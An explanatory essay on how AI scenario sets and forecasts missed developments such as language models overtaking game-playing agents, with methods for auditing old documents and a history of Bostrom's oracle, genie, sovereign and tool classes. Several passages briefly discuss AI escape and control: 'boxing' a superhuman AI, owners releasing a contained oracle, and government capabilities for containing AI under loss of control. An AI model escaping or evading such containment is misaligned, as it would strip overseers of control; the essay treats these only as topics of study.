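# AI developments that forecast scenarios did not anticipate, and what they show about the completeness of scenario sets

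## What a scenario set is and how it can miss a development

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners describe several possible futures, then check how a policy or budget would hold up in each. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that US defence planners, financial supervisors and the Dutch officials who manage flood risk all test their plans against many futures. Governments and research institutes now write scenarios for artificial intelligence (AI) as well.

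Much then depends on which scenarios are on the list. Several of the largest AI developments of the past decade were missing from planners' lists at the time, or appeared in a misleading form. Systems trained on text overtook the game-playing agents that many researchers had expected to lead. The text-trained systems also turned out to be able to learn new tasks from a few examples in their input. Chatbots reached the public well before useful robots did.

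### Scenarios, forecasts, surveys and sets

A scenario describes one way the future might go. It is meant for planning and need not be the most likely course. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a well-known example. It follows a single path from that year's systems, through AI that automates AI research, to very rapid gains in capability.

A forecast is a statement that an event will happen by a date, usually with a probability. AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported in 2026 that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The median is the date by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The group defines the event as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition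 is precise, but outsiders could not easily check whether a company had reached that point.

An expert survey collects forecasts from many specialists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The same survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two questions sound similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that wording can strongly affect the answers. A survey also produces no forecast for an event that nobody put on the questionnaire.

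A scenario set is the group of scenarios, or list of possible milestones, that a document or community treats as the futures worth considering. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five, from "Slow Burn", where progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The categories overlap. *AI 2027* describes itself as a "best guess", in a passage quoted in Manuel's Effective Altruism Forum post of the same name, so it is partly a forecast. A questionnaire's list of milestones is also a scenario set, even if its compilers did not intend it as one.

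The UK government's first set of AI scenarios, built in 2023, illustrates how a set can leave developments out. The team picked five factors that seemed both important and uncertain, such as capability, safety and geopolitics, and gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 possible combinations. The team removed combinations that looked incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. A planner could go back to the 27 discarded combinations, but a development that did not correspond to any of the five factors was never among the 32.

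The most visible factor that such sets share is the speed of AI progress. The Government Office for Science sorts its 2026 scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off, and *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes a "Plateau" scenario in which AI hits technical limits. Varying speed is sensible, but a set that varies mainly speed can miss a change in the kind of AI that succeeds.

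### Unlikely and unlisted

Giving an event a low probability is different from leaving it out of the scenario set. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, sets out four scenarios for how AI might advance or slow down. Suppose a planner takes four scenarios like these, treats them as mutually exclusive, and gives them probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. These add up to 100 per cent, which leaves nothing for a fifth scenario, even though the planner never judged it impossible and may never have thought of it.

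Now suppose a colleague has thought of the fifth future and gives it 2 per cent, trimming the others to 39.2, 29.4, 19.6 and 9.8. The two plans look almost identical at first, but they differ in how they respond to evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after some evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Say a surprising result is fifty times more likely if the fifth future is on its way than if it is not. The colleague's odds go from 2:98 to 100:98, a probability of about 51 per cent. The first planner's odds start at zero, and multiplying them by fifty leaves them there. That planner will probably read the result as support for whichever of the four futures fits it least badly.

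The usual fix is to add a catch-all entry, meaning "something not on this list", and give it a probability. If the catch-all gets 15 per cent, the probabilities of the four listed futures fall to 34, 25.5, 17 and 8.5 per cent, which leaves room for an unlisted one. But the entry does not describe any particular future, so nobody can rehearse a response to it. It is also hard to say how likely a given piece of evidence would be under the catch-all, and a planner needs that likelihood to apply Bayes' rule.

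Many scenario sets assign no probabilities. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its 2026 set and stresses that the real future may mix elements of all five scenarios. The arithmetic above does not apply directly to a set like this, but a future left out of it still loses attention, because officials test their plans only against the listed scenarios.

An institution's rules can also leave unlikely risks off its list. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, as Mengesha and colleagues describe it, excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those that its assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. A risk slightly below that threshold is missing from the ranking, as is any risk that no one raised.

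### Five grades of anticipation

A miss is a development that a scenario set did not contain, or contained only in a form that would have misled a planner. Judging the second kind requires a scale, because old documents often nearly describe a development without being much use.

COVID-19 is a convenient test event. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues fault the preparations for not accounting for spread by people without symptoms. The table uses this real case as its entry for the wrong form. The other documents are invented, and all are dated to about 2012.

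| Grade | What the old document contained |
|---|---|
| Absent | No pandemic of any kind |
| Mentioned in passing | One sentence in an annex: a new coronavirus might spread worldwide |
| Present in the wrong form or order | A pandemic, but of influenza, with no allowance for symptomless spread |
| Present with the wrong date | A coronavirus pandemic with symptomless spread, placed in the 2050s |
| Anticipated | The same pandemic, treated as a live possibility for the next ten years |

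Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an experiment in which people forecast scores on AI benchmarks, including MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Both AI experts and experienced generalist forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and Sarma and colleagues report that the true scores fell in the far right tail of the predicted distributions. The forecasters had all anticipated the development but misjudged its timing.

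The UK's 2026 set mentions the combination of highly capable AI and low adoption only in passing. The set is generally based on the assumption that more capable AI leads to wider use, and none of its five scenarios includes this combination. Its list of limitations includes the possibility that the two could occur together, for instance because of legal or organisational barriers. If that happens, a planner who worked only from the five scenarios will not have practised for it.

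Assigning these grades fairly requires rules about which documents count and how literally to read them, since their authors did not know what was coming.

### The techniques that led the field

Several of the misses involve a change in which technique researchers thought most promising, and three terms are hard to do without.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. The system tries moves, and training makes the moves that raised the score more likely.

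A language model is a system trained to predict the next piece of text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and predicts again.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building such a model, in which it learns to predict existing data. The developers show it a passage, compare its prediction with what came next, and adjust its weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) to make the right continuation a little more probable. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. In later stages, together called post-training, they shape the model into something people can use, with methods including reinforcement learning.

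In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and image recognition became the showpiece of AI research. By about the middle of the decade, attention had moved to game-playing agents trained with reinforcement learning. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built agents that learned Atari games from the screen, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Language models became prominent between 2018 and 2020, when the US company OpenAI introduced its first three GPT models.

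These dates are approximate, and the techniques overlapped throughout. The dates still matter for reading old documents, because someone writing scenarios in 2016 would have seen game-playing agents in the news but no GPT models. The emphasis has since moved again. The Government Office for Science attributes the gains up to mid-2024 mainly to more data and computing power in pretraining, and the largest recent gains to post-training.

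### The objection that scenarios are not predictions

When someone audits their old scenarios, planners can reply that a scenario is a tool for preparing, so it cannot be wrong. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the published version of the 2023 set, says of its scenarios, "They are not predictions." The 2026 edition repeats this and adds that scenarios are not meant to be exhaustive.

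The RAND review extends the argument to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating these forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". They have in mind defence planning, where officials who disagree about how likely a crisis over Taiwan is still prepare for one because it is plausible and would matter a great deal. They also argue that planning for hard cases often produces tools that are useful in easier ones. On this view, a scenario set should be judged by the readiness it produced, and omitting an event that later happened does not count against it.

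The language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the RAND text from the lead researcher's outlines. The human authors checked the facts, verified the citations and revised. They saw no systematic bias in the errors they corrected, though they watched for blind spots that the models might share. They were right to worry about this because the text reviews which futures people have considered.

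The objection is partly correct. The five UK scenarios differ on how far AI will have advanced by 2030, so most of them will not come about as written, and it would be unreasonable to fault them for that. But scenarios are meant to help people prepare, and they can fail at that by omitting what later happens. Mengesha and colleagues judge that planning for influenza left the UK's response to COVID-19 ineffective. That is a harsh verdict to give in one sentence, but the mechanism is clear enough, since planners who had not pictured symptomless spread had little reason to prepare for it.

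In their American example, which is clearer, the Federal Emergency Management Agency based its list of the capabilities the country needed on fifteen planning scenarios, twelve of which concerned terrorism. The list was skewed towards terrorism at the expense of other threats. This skew did not require anyone to predict that four in five disasters would be terrorist attacks.

Mengesha and colleagues found a similar dependence in a pilot for AI. They collected scenarios in four classes (loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats) and rated which government capabilities each scenario required. Only the worst scenarios, those that threaten human survival, required capabilities for containing AI systems and the computing infrastructure they run on. A government working from a set without those scenarios would have had no reason to include containment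 in its list of capabilities.

The same pilot also partly supports the objectors. Under most of the decision rules the team tried, the top of the ranking hardly changed, and coordination within government and joint action between countries nearly always led. General capacities like these may well remain good priorities even when the list of scenarios is poor. Both results are weak evidence, because the team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice. Together they suggest that omissions do the most damage to specific preparations, which someone has to think of in advance.

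Another problem with structuring scenarios around forecasts is that a development no forecast covers gets no scenario either. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating trends cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Their own analysis largely assumes that investment and improvement will continue on their current trajectory, and they mention a long stagnation without working it out.

The Government Office for Science advises policymakers to test their plans against shocks as well as its scenarios, including events they do not expect, to reduce blind spots. Its example of an unexpected event is worldwide support for industry safety standards, but global cooperation is already one of the six factors from which the Office built the scenarios.

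## Rules for judging whether an old document anticipated an event

Two people can grade the same old predictions and get very different results. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that 86 per cent of his have come true. Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, got 7 per cent when grading a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's supporters had cited for the 86 per cent figure.

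Audits of scenario sets are open to the same problem. The best protection is to make the important choices before reading the old documents. A workable order is:

1. Choose the documents by a written rule.
2. Choose the developments by a rule that does not favour surprises.
3. Describe each development twice, once broadly and once in detail.
4. Grade every pairing of a document with a development on the five-grade scale, from absent to anticipated.
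5. Have a second person grade the same pairings without seeing the first person's grades.
6. Publish both sets of grades and report how far they differ.

### Choosing the documents

An auditor who searches everything written before an event will nearly always find a description of it. That shows the idea existed, but not that planners were using it. The rule should therefore limit the search to documents that were published before a fixed date and that funders, governments or laboratories relied on at the time.

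The evidence of influence should also come from the period, because a document may be famous now only because it turned out to be right. Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes one attempt to avoid this problem. Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they are known as the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb graded only their non-fiction, which had not made them famous. Even so, writers whose imagined futures aged badly may have been forgotten, in which case these three would be better-than-average forecasters.

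Luu's review shows how much the results depend on which forecasters are selected. He started from Wikipedia's list of futurists, and the most accurate of those he could score was right 10 per cent of the time. For comparison, he added people he remembered as good predictors, including the programmer Steve Yegge (50 per cent) and the economist Bryan Caplan (100 per cent). He acknowledges that choosing from memory can introduce biases.

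Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, used written criteria to choose documents for a study of old forecasts. The researchers registered their plan in advance but had to depart from it, because one document turned out not to fit and they needed others to reach their target of 400 forecasts. Such changes do little harm if the auditor makes them before grading and reports them. One of Muehlhauser's criteria would not suit a scenario audit, because it would exclude many scenario sets. He required authors who wanted to say which events were more likely, not merely to "paint possible futures".

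Obscure documents are arguably worth including, because good ideas often start at the edge of a field and a rule that counts only influential documents would miss them. An auditor can search obscure documents separately and report whether anyone had the idea. If the two searches share one grade, a single forgotten paragraph can hide the fact that every major funder failed to anticipate the event.

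The cut-off date is also open to dispute. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (2023), Lukas Gloor argues that something like the release of ChatGPT became foreseeable as a possibility between GPT-2 and GPT-3, roughly in 2019 or 2020. He thinks it would be a lot to expect anyone to have singled out today's language models before then. A planner might reply that foresight is only useful if it comes early enough to act on. If a government needs five years to build some capability, the auditor should grade documents at least five years older than the event.

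### Choosing the developments

An audit that starts from events people remember as surprises, such as language models overtaking game-playing agents, can show how scenario sets go wrong but not how often, because it leaves out the developments that everyone expected.

To estimate completeness, the auditor can use a list of developments compiled for another purpose, such as every main entry in ten years of an annual review of AI. The auditor can also ask specialists who have not read the scenario documents to name the twenty most important developments of the period. Both lists still depend on a present-day view of what was important.

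Picking surprises on purpose is reasonable if the aim is to find causes. Air-crash investigators learn a lot from crashes without sampling safe landings, but they cannot use the crashes to work out how safe flying is.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as one development, and should do so before looking at any documents, because the choice affects the count. In 1986 Clarke wrote a sentence listing jobs that the descendants of factory robots would do by 2019. Arb split it into separate claims, which added four successes (undersea explorers, crime fighters, construction workers and nuclear plant inspectors) and one failure ("cybernetic companions") to Clarke's record. "Chatbots reach the public" could similarly be counted as one development or five.

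### Describing each development at two levels

Most disputes about whether someone foresaw an event are about how much detail the forecast had to get right. Almost all events or almost none were foreseen, depending on how exactly they are described. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Luu graded nine predictions that Yegge made in 2004 and gave him 4.5 out of 9 for the predictions as written, but between 7 and 8 if he only had to get the direction right.

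A broad description of an event tests whether an old document contained the general idea, while a detailed one tests whether it contained the features that would have changed a plan. A good rule is to include only details of that kind. For example, a description of the first popular chatbot can omit its name, which would not have changed anyone's plans, but should mention that anyone with a web browser could use it, because that might have changed them.

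Judging each document against both a broad and a detailed description of the event is a compromise. A single level of detail would be simpler and give one headline number, but the choice of level would largely determine the result. A checklist of a dozen features would give a fuller picture, but the auditor would have to decide how much each feature counts. A document that does well on the broad description and badly on the detailed one probably contained the right idea in a form that planners could not use.

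### A disagreement about the release of AI tools

Gloor's post led to a disagreement that makes a good test case. He wrote that, to his knowledge, no one had highlighted a future in which companies gradually improve AI tools, sell them and connect them to the internet. In this future, safety groups might test the tools for dangerous abilities, but it would still be hard to build political mechanisms that slow a laboratory down after a bad test result or end the habit of releasing models by default. People in early discussions of AI risk had instead spent a lot of time on "boxing", the question of whether a superhuman AI kept in isolation could get out.

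The researcher Kaj Sotala replied that something like this had always been among his default scenarios. He quoted a survey of AI risk that he and Roman Yampolskiy published in 2015. They wrote that businesses had strong financial reasons to automate one job after another with narrow AI, which often needs major changes before it can do a new task. As the remaining jobs required more flexibility, the incentive to build general AI would grow. They also reported an argument that regulation was unlikely, partly because nobody could define dangerous AI clearly. They expected the owners of an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, to be tempted to let it act by itself.

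The table grades the quoted passages at both levels.

| | Broad description | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Companies deploy more and more capable AI for profit, without isolating it, and regulation lags behind | Companies sell general-purpose AI tools, still well short of superhuman, and put them online; outside groups test them for dangerous abilities, but a bad result does not oblige anyone to stop |
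| What the 2015 passages contain | Profit drives deployment, owners release even AI that was meant to be contained, and regulation is unlikely | Narrow systems spread first and general AI comes at the end; there is nothing about safety tests or about releasing one general model to everyone |
| Grade | Anticipated | Present in the wrong form or order |

So Sotala is right about the broad description and Gloor about the detailed one. Sotala conceded much of this when he said that his version lacked the culture of releasing models, because that requires the idea of widely applicable pretrained models. A strict coder might grade the detailed description as absent, but "wrong form" seems fairer, since the passages describe the right commercial pressure and attach it to the wrong kind of system.

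A planner who read the 2015 survey could have learned not to rely on isolation, but would not have learned to prepare industry-wide tests with agreed consequences, the work Gloor wishes had started sooner.

Gloor's standard for highlighting a scenario is stricter than the five grades. He requires enough detail to single the scenario out and a non-trivial probability. The passages Sotala quoted give no probability for this future, and neither do many scenario sets, so an auditor who applied the standard literally would fail them regardless of their content.

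The exchange also shows why we need a rule about influence. Sotala pointed to a diagram in his 2018 book chapter that showed escape from a box as only one way an AI could come to act freely, and one that would not matter if people released the AI anyway. Another reader joked that Sotala had hidden the idea in chapter 22 of a book. This reader had bought the book and read part of it without seeing the chapter, which Sotala had also posted online. One reader's experience is weak evidence about influence, and citations from before the cut-off date would be better.

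### Grading when the outcome is known

Sotala chose his passages years later, when he knew what to look for. Anyone coding old documents in 2026 also knows what to look for and is exposed to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was.

The classic experiments are in Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read about 150 words describing an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. They also saw four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that gave a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description.

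Fischhoff used four events and ran the experiment six times, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all 24, people who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than people who had read no ending. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. In one group of students, those who had read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent.

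In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The average difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, students who had read an ending guessed how uninformed students had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8. Telling a coder to forget what happened therefore probably won't help much.

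The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of one detail, that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", on a seven-point scale. Those who had read of a British victory gave it 5.78 on average, and those who had read of a Gurka victory gave it 4.11. A coder reading a 2015 document could easily do the same, noticing a sentence about AI that answers questions and skimming the pages about everything else.

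FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The report of the other failure, by Pinto (2024), has a very similar title and describes its main result in almost the same words, so the two failures may come from the same data.

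Roese and Vohs put the wider literature at more than 800 papers in their review *Hindsight bias* (2012), with evidence from areas such as labour disputes and medical diagnosis. The bias is probably real, but its size varies too much for an auditor to correct grades by a fixed amount.

A coder's task also differs from that of Fischhoff's students, because the coder compares a description with a text that later events can't change. Hindsight probably matters most where a grade requires judgement, for example about whether the text presents a future as a serious possibility or only mentions it in passing. Hindsight would tend to raise those grades, which makes old scenario sets look more complete than they were.

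Unfamiliar wording can cause a coder to overlook a correct claim. For example, someone who searches for "chatbot" will miss a forecast that used the word "oracle". Gavin Leech, who led Arb's study, writes that he often smirked at an old claim and then realised it was true under a different name.

Following Fischhoff's use of false endings, the auditor can add some developments that never happened, such as brain implants becoming a common way to use AI, and have the coder grade those too. If the coder finds passing mentions of these as often as of real events, a passing mention is weak evidence of foresight. Coders will know that the invented events are false, but the comparison still shows how easily a vague document matches almost anything.

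### Using a second coder

The second coder should not see the first coder's grades or know what result the auditor expects. In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), which applies Arb's scale to a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, the grader scored the predictions in about an hour, shared the scores with another reader and then changed several of them. The changes may well have made the scores more accurate, but the published scores do not show how much two independent readers would have disagreed.

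The same author tried a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as a grader. Its correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. Newer models would probably do better, but a model trained on recent text also has the outcome in its training data. A model trained only on text from before the event would make a better blind coder.

Open criticism is an alternative to blind grading. Arb offers to pay anyone who points out an error in its data, which is a good way to catch factual mistakes but a less good way to settle how to read a sentence. For example, Heinlein predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar network. Arb's data listed this as correct. When a reader objected, Arb's data collector agreed to change it to ambiguous, but the reader still thought it was a plain miss. It makes sense to grade blind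 first, discuss afterwards, and publish the grades from both stages.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairings that the coders grade the same, but some of those matches may be due to chance. Suppose the coders agree on 70 per cent of pairings, and each grades 60 per cent as absent, 20 per cent as wrong form, 10 per cent as mentioned in passing, and 5 per cent as each of the other two grades. If they had assigned grades at random in these proportions, they would have agreed on 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05², or 41.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (70 − 41.5) / (100 − 41.5), or about 0.49, so the coders got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

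The auditor should also calculate the main result separately for each coder. If one coder finds 12 misses among 20 developments and the other finds 16, the auditor should report a range of 60 to 80 per cent, because an average of 70 would hide the disagreement.

### Why scoring predictions does not reveal omissions

Arb's method is an obvious choice for a scenario audit. The team collected 475 files, about a third of the three authors' non-fiction, and extracted the predictions about technology. It scored each prediction 0 if it was unambiguously wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was unambiguously right.

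Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 to 5, so that writers would not look good just for making safe ones. A 1 meant the prediction was already generally known, a 2 that it was expert consensus, a 3 that it was speculative but on trend, a 4 that it was above trend or oddly detailed, and a 5 that it was prescient, with no trend to base it on. The table gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The percentages exclude ambiguous cases, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

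| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right | Share right, difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky considers this record fine overall, with Asimov the most impressive, though he acknowledges there is no clear benchmark. Asimov's share of correct predictions ranges from 35 per cent if all the ambiguous cases count as wrong to 56 per cent if they all count as right. The difficulty ratings are open to hindsight bias, because a modern grader has to guess how obvious something looked in 1964.

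The bigger problem for a scenario audit is that Arb's data contains only claims that somebody made. A development that none of the three writers mentioned has no row, so it cannot lower anyone's score. In an extreme example, Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, which Luu attributes to mostly betting on the safe side against people with unrealistic opinions. Luu points out that someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely, so Caplan's perfect score is not much help to someone building a scenario set.

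Suppose a scenario set makes ten statements and eight come true. Twenty important developments occur over the same period, and the set included four of them. Its accuracy is 80 per cent and its completeness is 20 per cent. Rating the ten statements by difficulty would not change the completeness figure, because the sixteen missing developments are not among them.

An audit that starts from the developments will find those sixteen but miss the statements that turned out false. A document that listed every imaginable future would score perfectly on completeness but be useless for planning, so the auditor should also report how many futures each set contained.

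## Language models overtake reinforcement-learning agents

Game-playing agents and language models learn differently, which helps explain why games looked more promising in 2016 and why reinforcement learning came back after language models had overtaken the agents.

### How an agent learns a game

The 2015 version of DeepMind's Atari agent is a simple example of a reinforcement-learning agent. At each step, it received a state (the last four frames on the screen) and chose an action from at most 18 joystick moves. The game then produced a new state and a reward, which was plus one if the score rose, minus one if it fell, and zero otherwise.

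The agent's objective was the return, which adds up all the later rewards and gives distant ones less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a point received 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37 of a point received now. Chance affects how a game goes, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all the ways the game might continue.

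The Atari agent learned a function Q(s, a), its estimate of the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing well afterwards. Suppose the estimate for moving left is 5. The agent moves left and gets a reward of 1, and the best estimate in the new state is 6. With future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99, the move is now estimated to be worth 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so training shifts the old estimate from 5 towards 6.94. Over millions of moves, these updates raise the estimates for earlier moves that made later points possible. The agent starts by playing at random and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate.

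Reinforcement learning looked like a natural route to general AI for several reasons. The same algorithm, with the same settings, learned 49 games. It needed no examples of good play, so human skill did not limit it. AlphaGo had started by imitating human games, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play and became stronger, which made it seem that AI would eventually not need human data. Many people already thought of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, which is close to what these agents did.

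### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining reduces the average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each next token:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token given the ones before it. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.25, that position adds about 1.39 to the sum. A probability of 0.5 would have added about 0.69, and a probability of 1 would have added 0.

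The text supplies the correct next token at every position, so a passage of a thousand tokens gives a language model about a thousand corrections. A game agent may play for minutes before it gets any reward. The language model also does not act during pretraining, since its predictions do not affect which text comes next. It learns whatever it does about facts, arithmetic or how people argue because this helps it predict what people wrote.

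In 2016 few researchers saw language modeling as a route to general AI. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google justified better language models mainly by their usefulness for other tasks, such as speech recognition and translation. They also noted that their best models were the largest they could fit into memory, an observation that proved very important.

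### What OpenAI and Bostrom expected

OpenAI (2016) published four technical goals on 20 June 2016, about six months after its founding, in a post signed by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The first goal was to measure progress by how well an agent achieves its user's goals across many environments in OpenAI Gym, the company's collection of training tasks for agents. The environments would include games, robotics and language tasks, and would share one format for observations and actions so that a single agent could run in all of them.

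The other three goals were to build a robot that could do basic housework, an agent that could carry out a complex task described in language and ask for clarification if the task was ambiguous, and a single agent that could solve any game in the metric.

The founders thought that promising algorithms already existed for language tasks such as question answering and translation. They saw none for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions, and they expected to develop "new learning algorithms and paradigms" for these. The post mentions generative models, the family that includes language models, only when discussing games, as something an agent would need in order to learn games quickly and well.

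The post also allowed for surprises. The founders wrote that their current ideas would not be enough, and OpenAI was spending a significant part of its research effort on fundamental work, especially ideas that did not fit its current worldview. This work served as a catch-all for possibilities the post did not describe. One of those was that predicting text would work, and researchers were free to try it.

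Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a work of philosophy that was very influential among people worried about AI, sorted powerful AI systems into classes. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), part of a reading guide to the book, summarises three of them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-term.

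Grace's *Superintelligence 16* (2014) discusses the fourth class, the tool, which Bostrom defined as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". In 2012, Holden Karnofsky had given the popular example of Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it.

Bostrom was comparing ways to control a very powerful AI, and his classes do not depend on how developers would build one. He also thought that each class could more or less imitate the others. Still, Grace noticed that he seemed to assume a powerful tool would search through possible outputs for one that scored well. She suggested that a tool could instead describe the likely consequences of a plan, selecting its output for accuracy rather than for its effect on the world, and might do so without any search. This describes a predictive model fairly well, but it appeared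 in a note in an online reading group, not in the book.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, with about 117 million parameters (weights). GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion and was trained on about 8 million web pages. It could write several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI held back the full model until November because it was worried about misuse. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, though the training method had hardly changed.

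Game-playing agents were still improving during these years. OpenAI's agents beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, and that October DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had reached the top league of human players in StarCraft II. Someone writing scenarios in 2019 could reasonably have taken these as the year's main AI results.

But each of those agents could play only one game. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions, write simple code and imitate newspaper articles, and users could switch it from one task to another by changing the text they gave it. Language models overtook the agents in the sense that they were much closer to being general, even though GPT-3 would have lost badly at StarCraft.

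OpenAI's founders could fairly say that they had expected new methods for language and had got one in the transformer, the 2017 network design behind the GPT models. But the training objective, predicting the next piece of text, was old. Claude Shannon was estimating the probability of the next letter in English text around 1950. Nearly everyone missed how much a model could learn from this objective with a large enough network and enough training data.

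### Whether GPT fits Bostrom's classes

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, a writer using the name janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that GPT belonged to none of Bostrom's classes. The essay is about models that have only been pretrained, and it considers each class in turn.

An oracle should try to give true answers, but GPT is trained to predict text, whether the text is true or false. If a user asks it a question, it may continue with more questions or with a common mistake. A genie should obey commands, but GPT processes a command as more text to continue. A sovereign pursues an objective, while GPT will write a villain's plan and then, just as readily, the villain's defeat. Unlike an ordinary tool such as a route planner, GPT was not designed for a particular task.

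With the right prompt, though, the same model can behave like any of these. The essay therefore distinguishes the model, which it calls a simulator, from the characters and processes that appear in the model's output. One model can produce two characters with opposite goals, and neither goal belongs to the model. Earlier arguments about dangerous AI had mostly assumed that the system itself pursued a goal.

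Language models can reasonably be placed in Bostrom's classes. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) lists ChatGPT as an oracle and OpenAI's custom GPTs, which can take actions, as genies. This reading is sensible if the classes describe how people use a system. Even the *Simulators* essay acknowledges that a model set up behind an interface to answer questions looks very much like an oracle.

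The classes fit less well as premises for safety arguments. Grace's guide quotes an old reply from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to people who proposed building a harmless oracle. He argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, so a system that answers questions would be a powerful optimiser even if nobody noticed. GPT-3 showed that a system could usefully answer many questions without its developers giving it such goals, though this doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument for much more capable systems.

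Another objection concerns the word "simulator". A critic commenting on the essay pointed out that many predictions cannot come from imitating the author step by step. For example, someone can write a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse) followed by the original message. The author had the message first, but a model that reads the hash first would have to reverse it to predict the message. The critic had also seen readers conclude that a simulator of human text could never outperform humans, which has turned out to be wrong.

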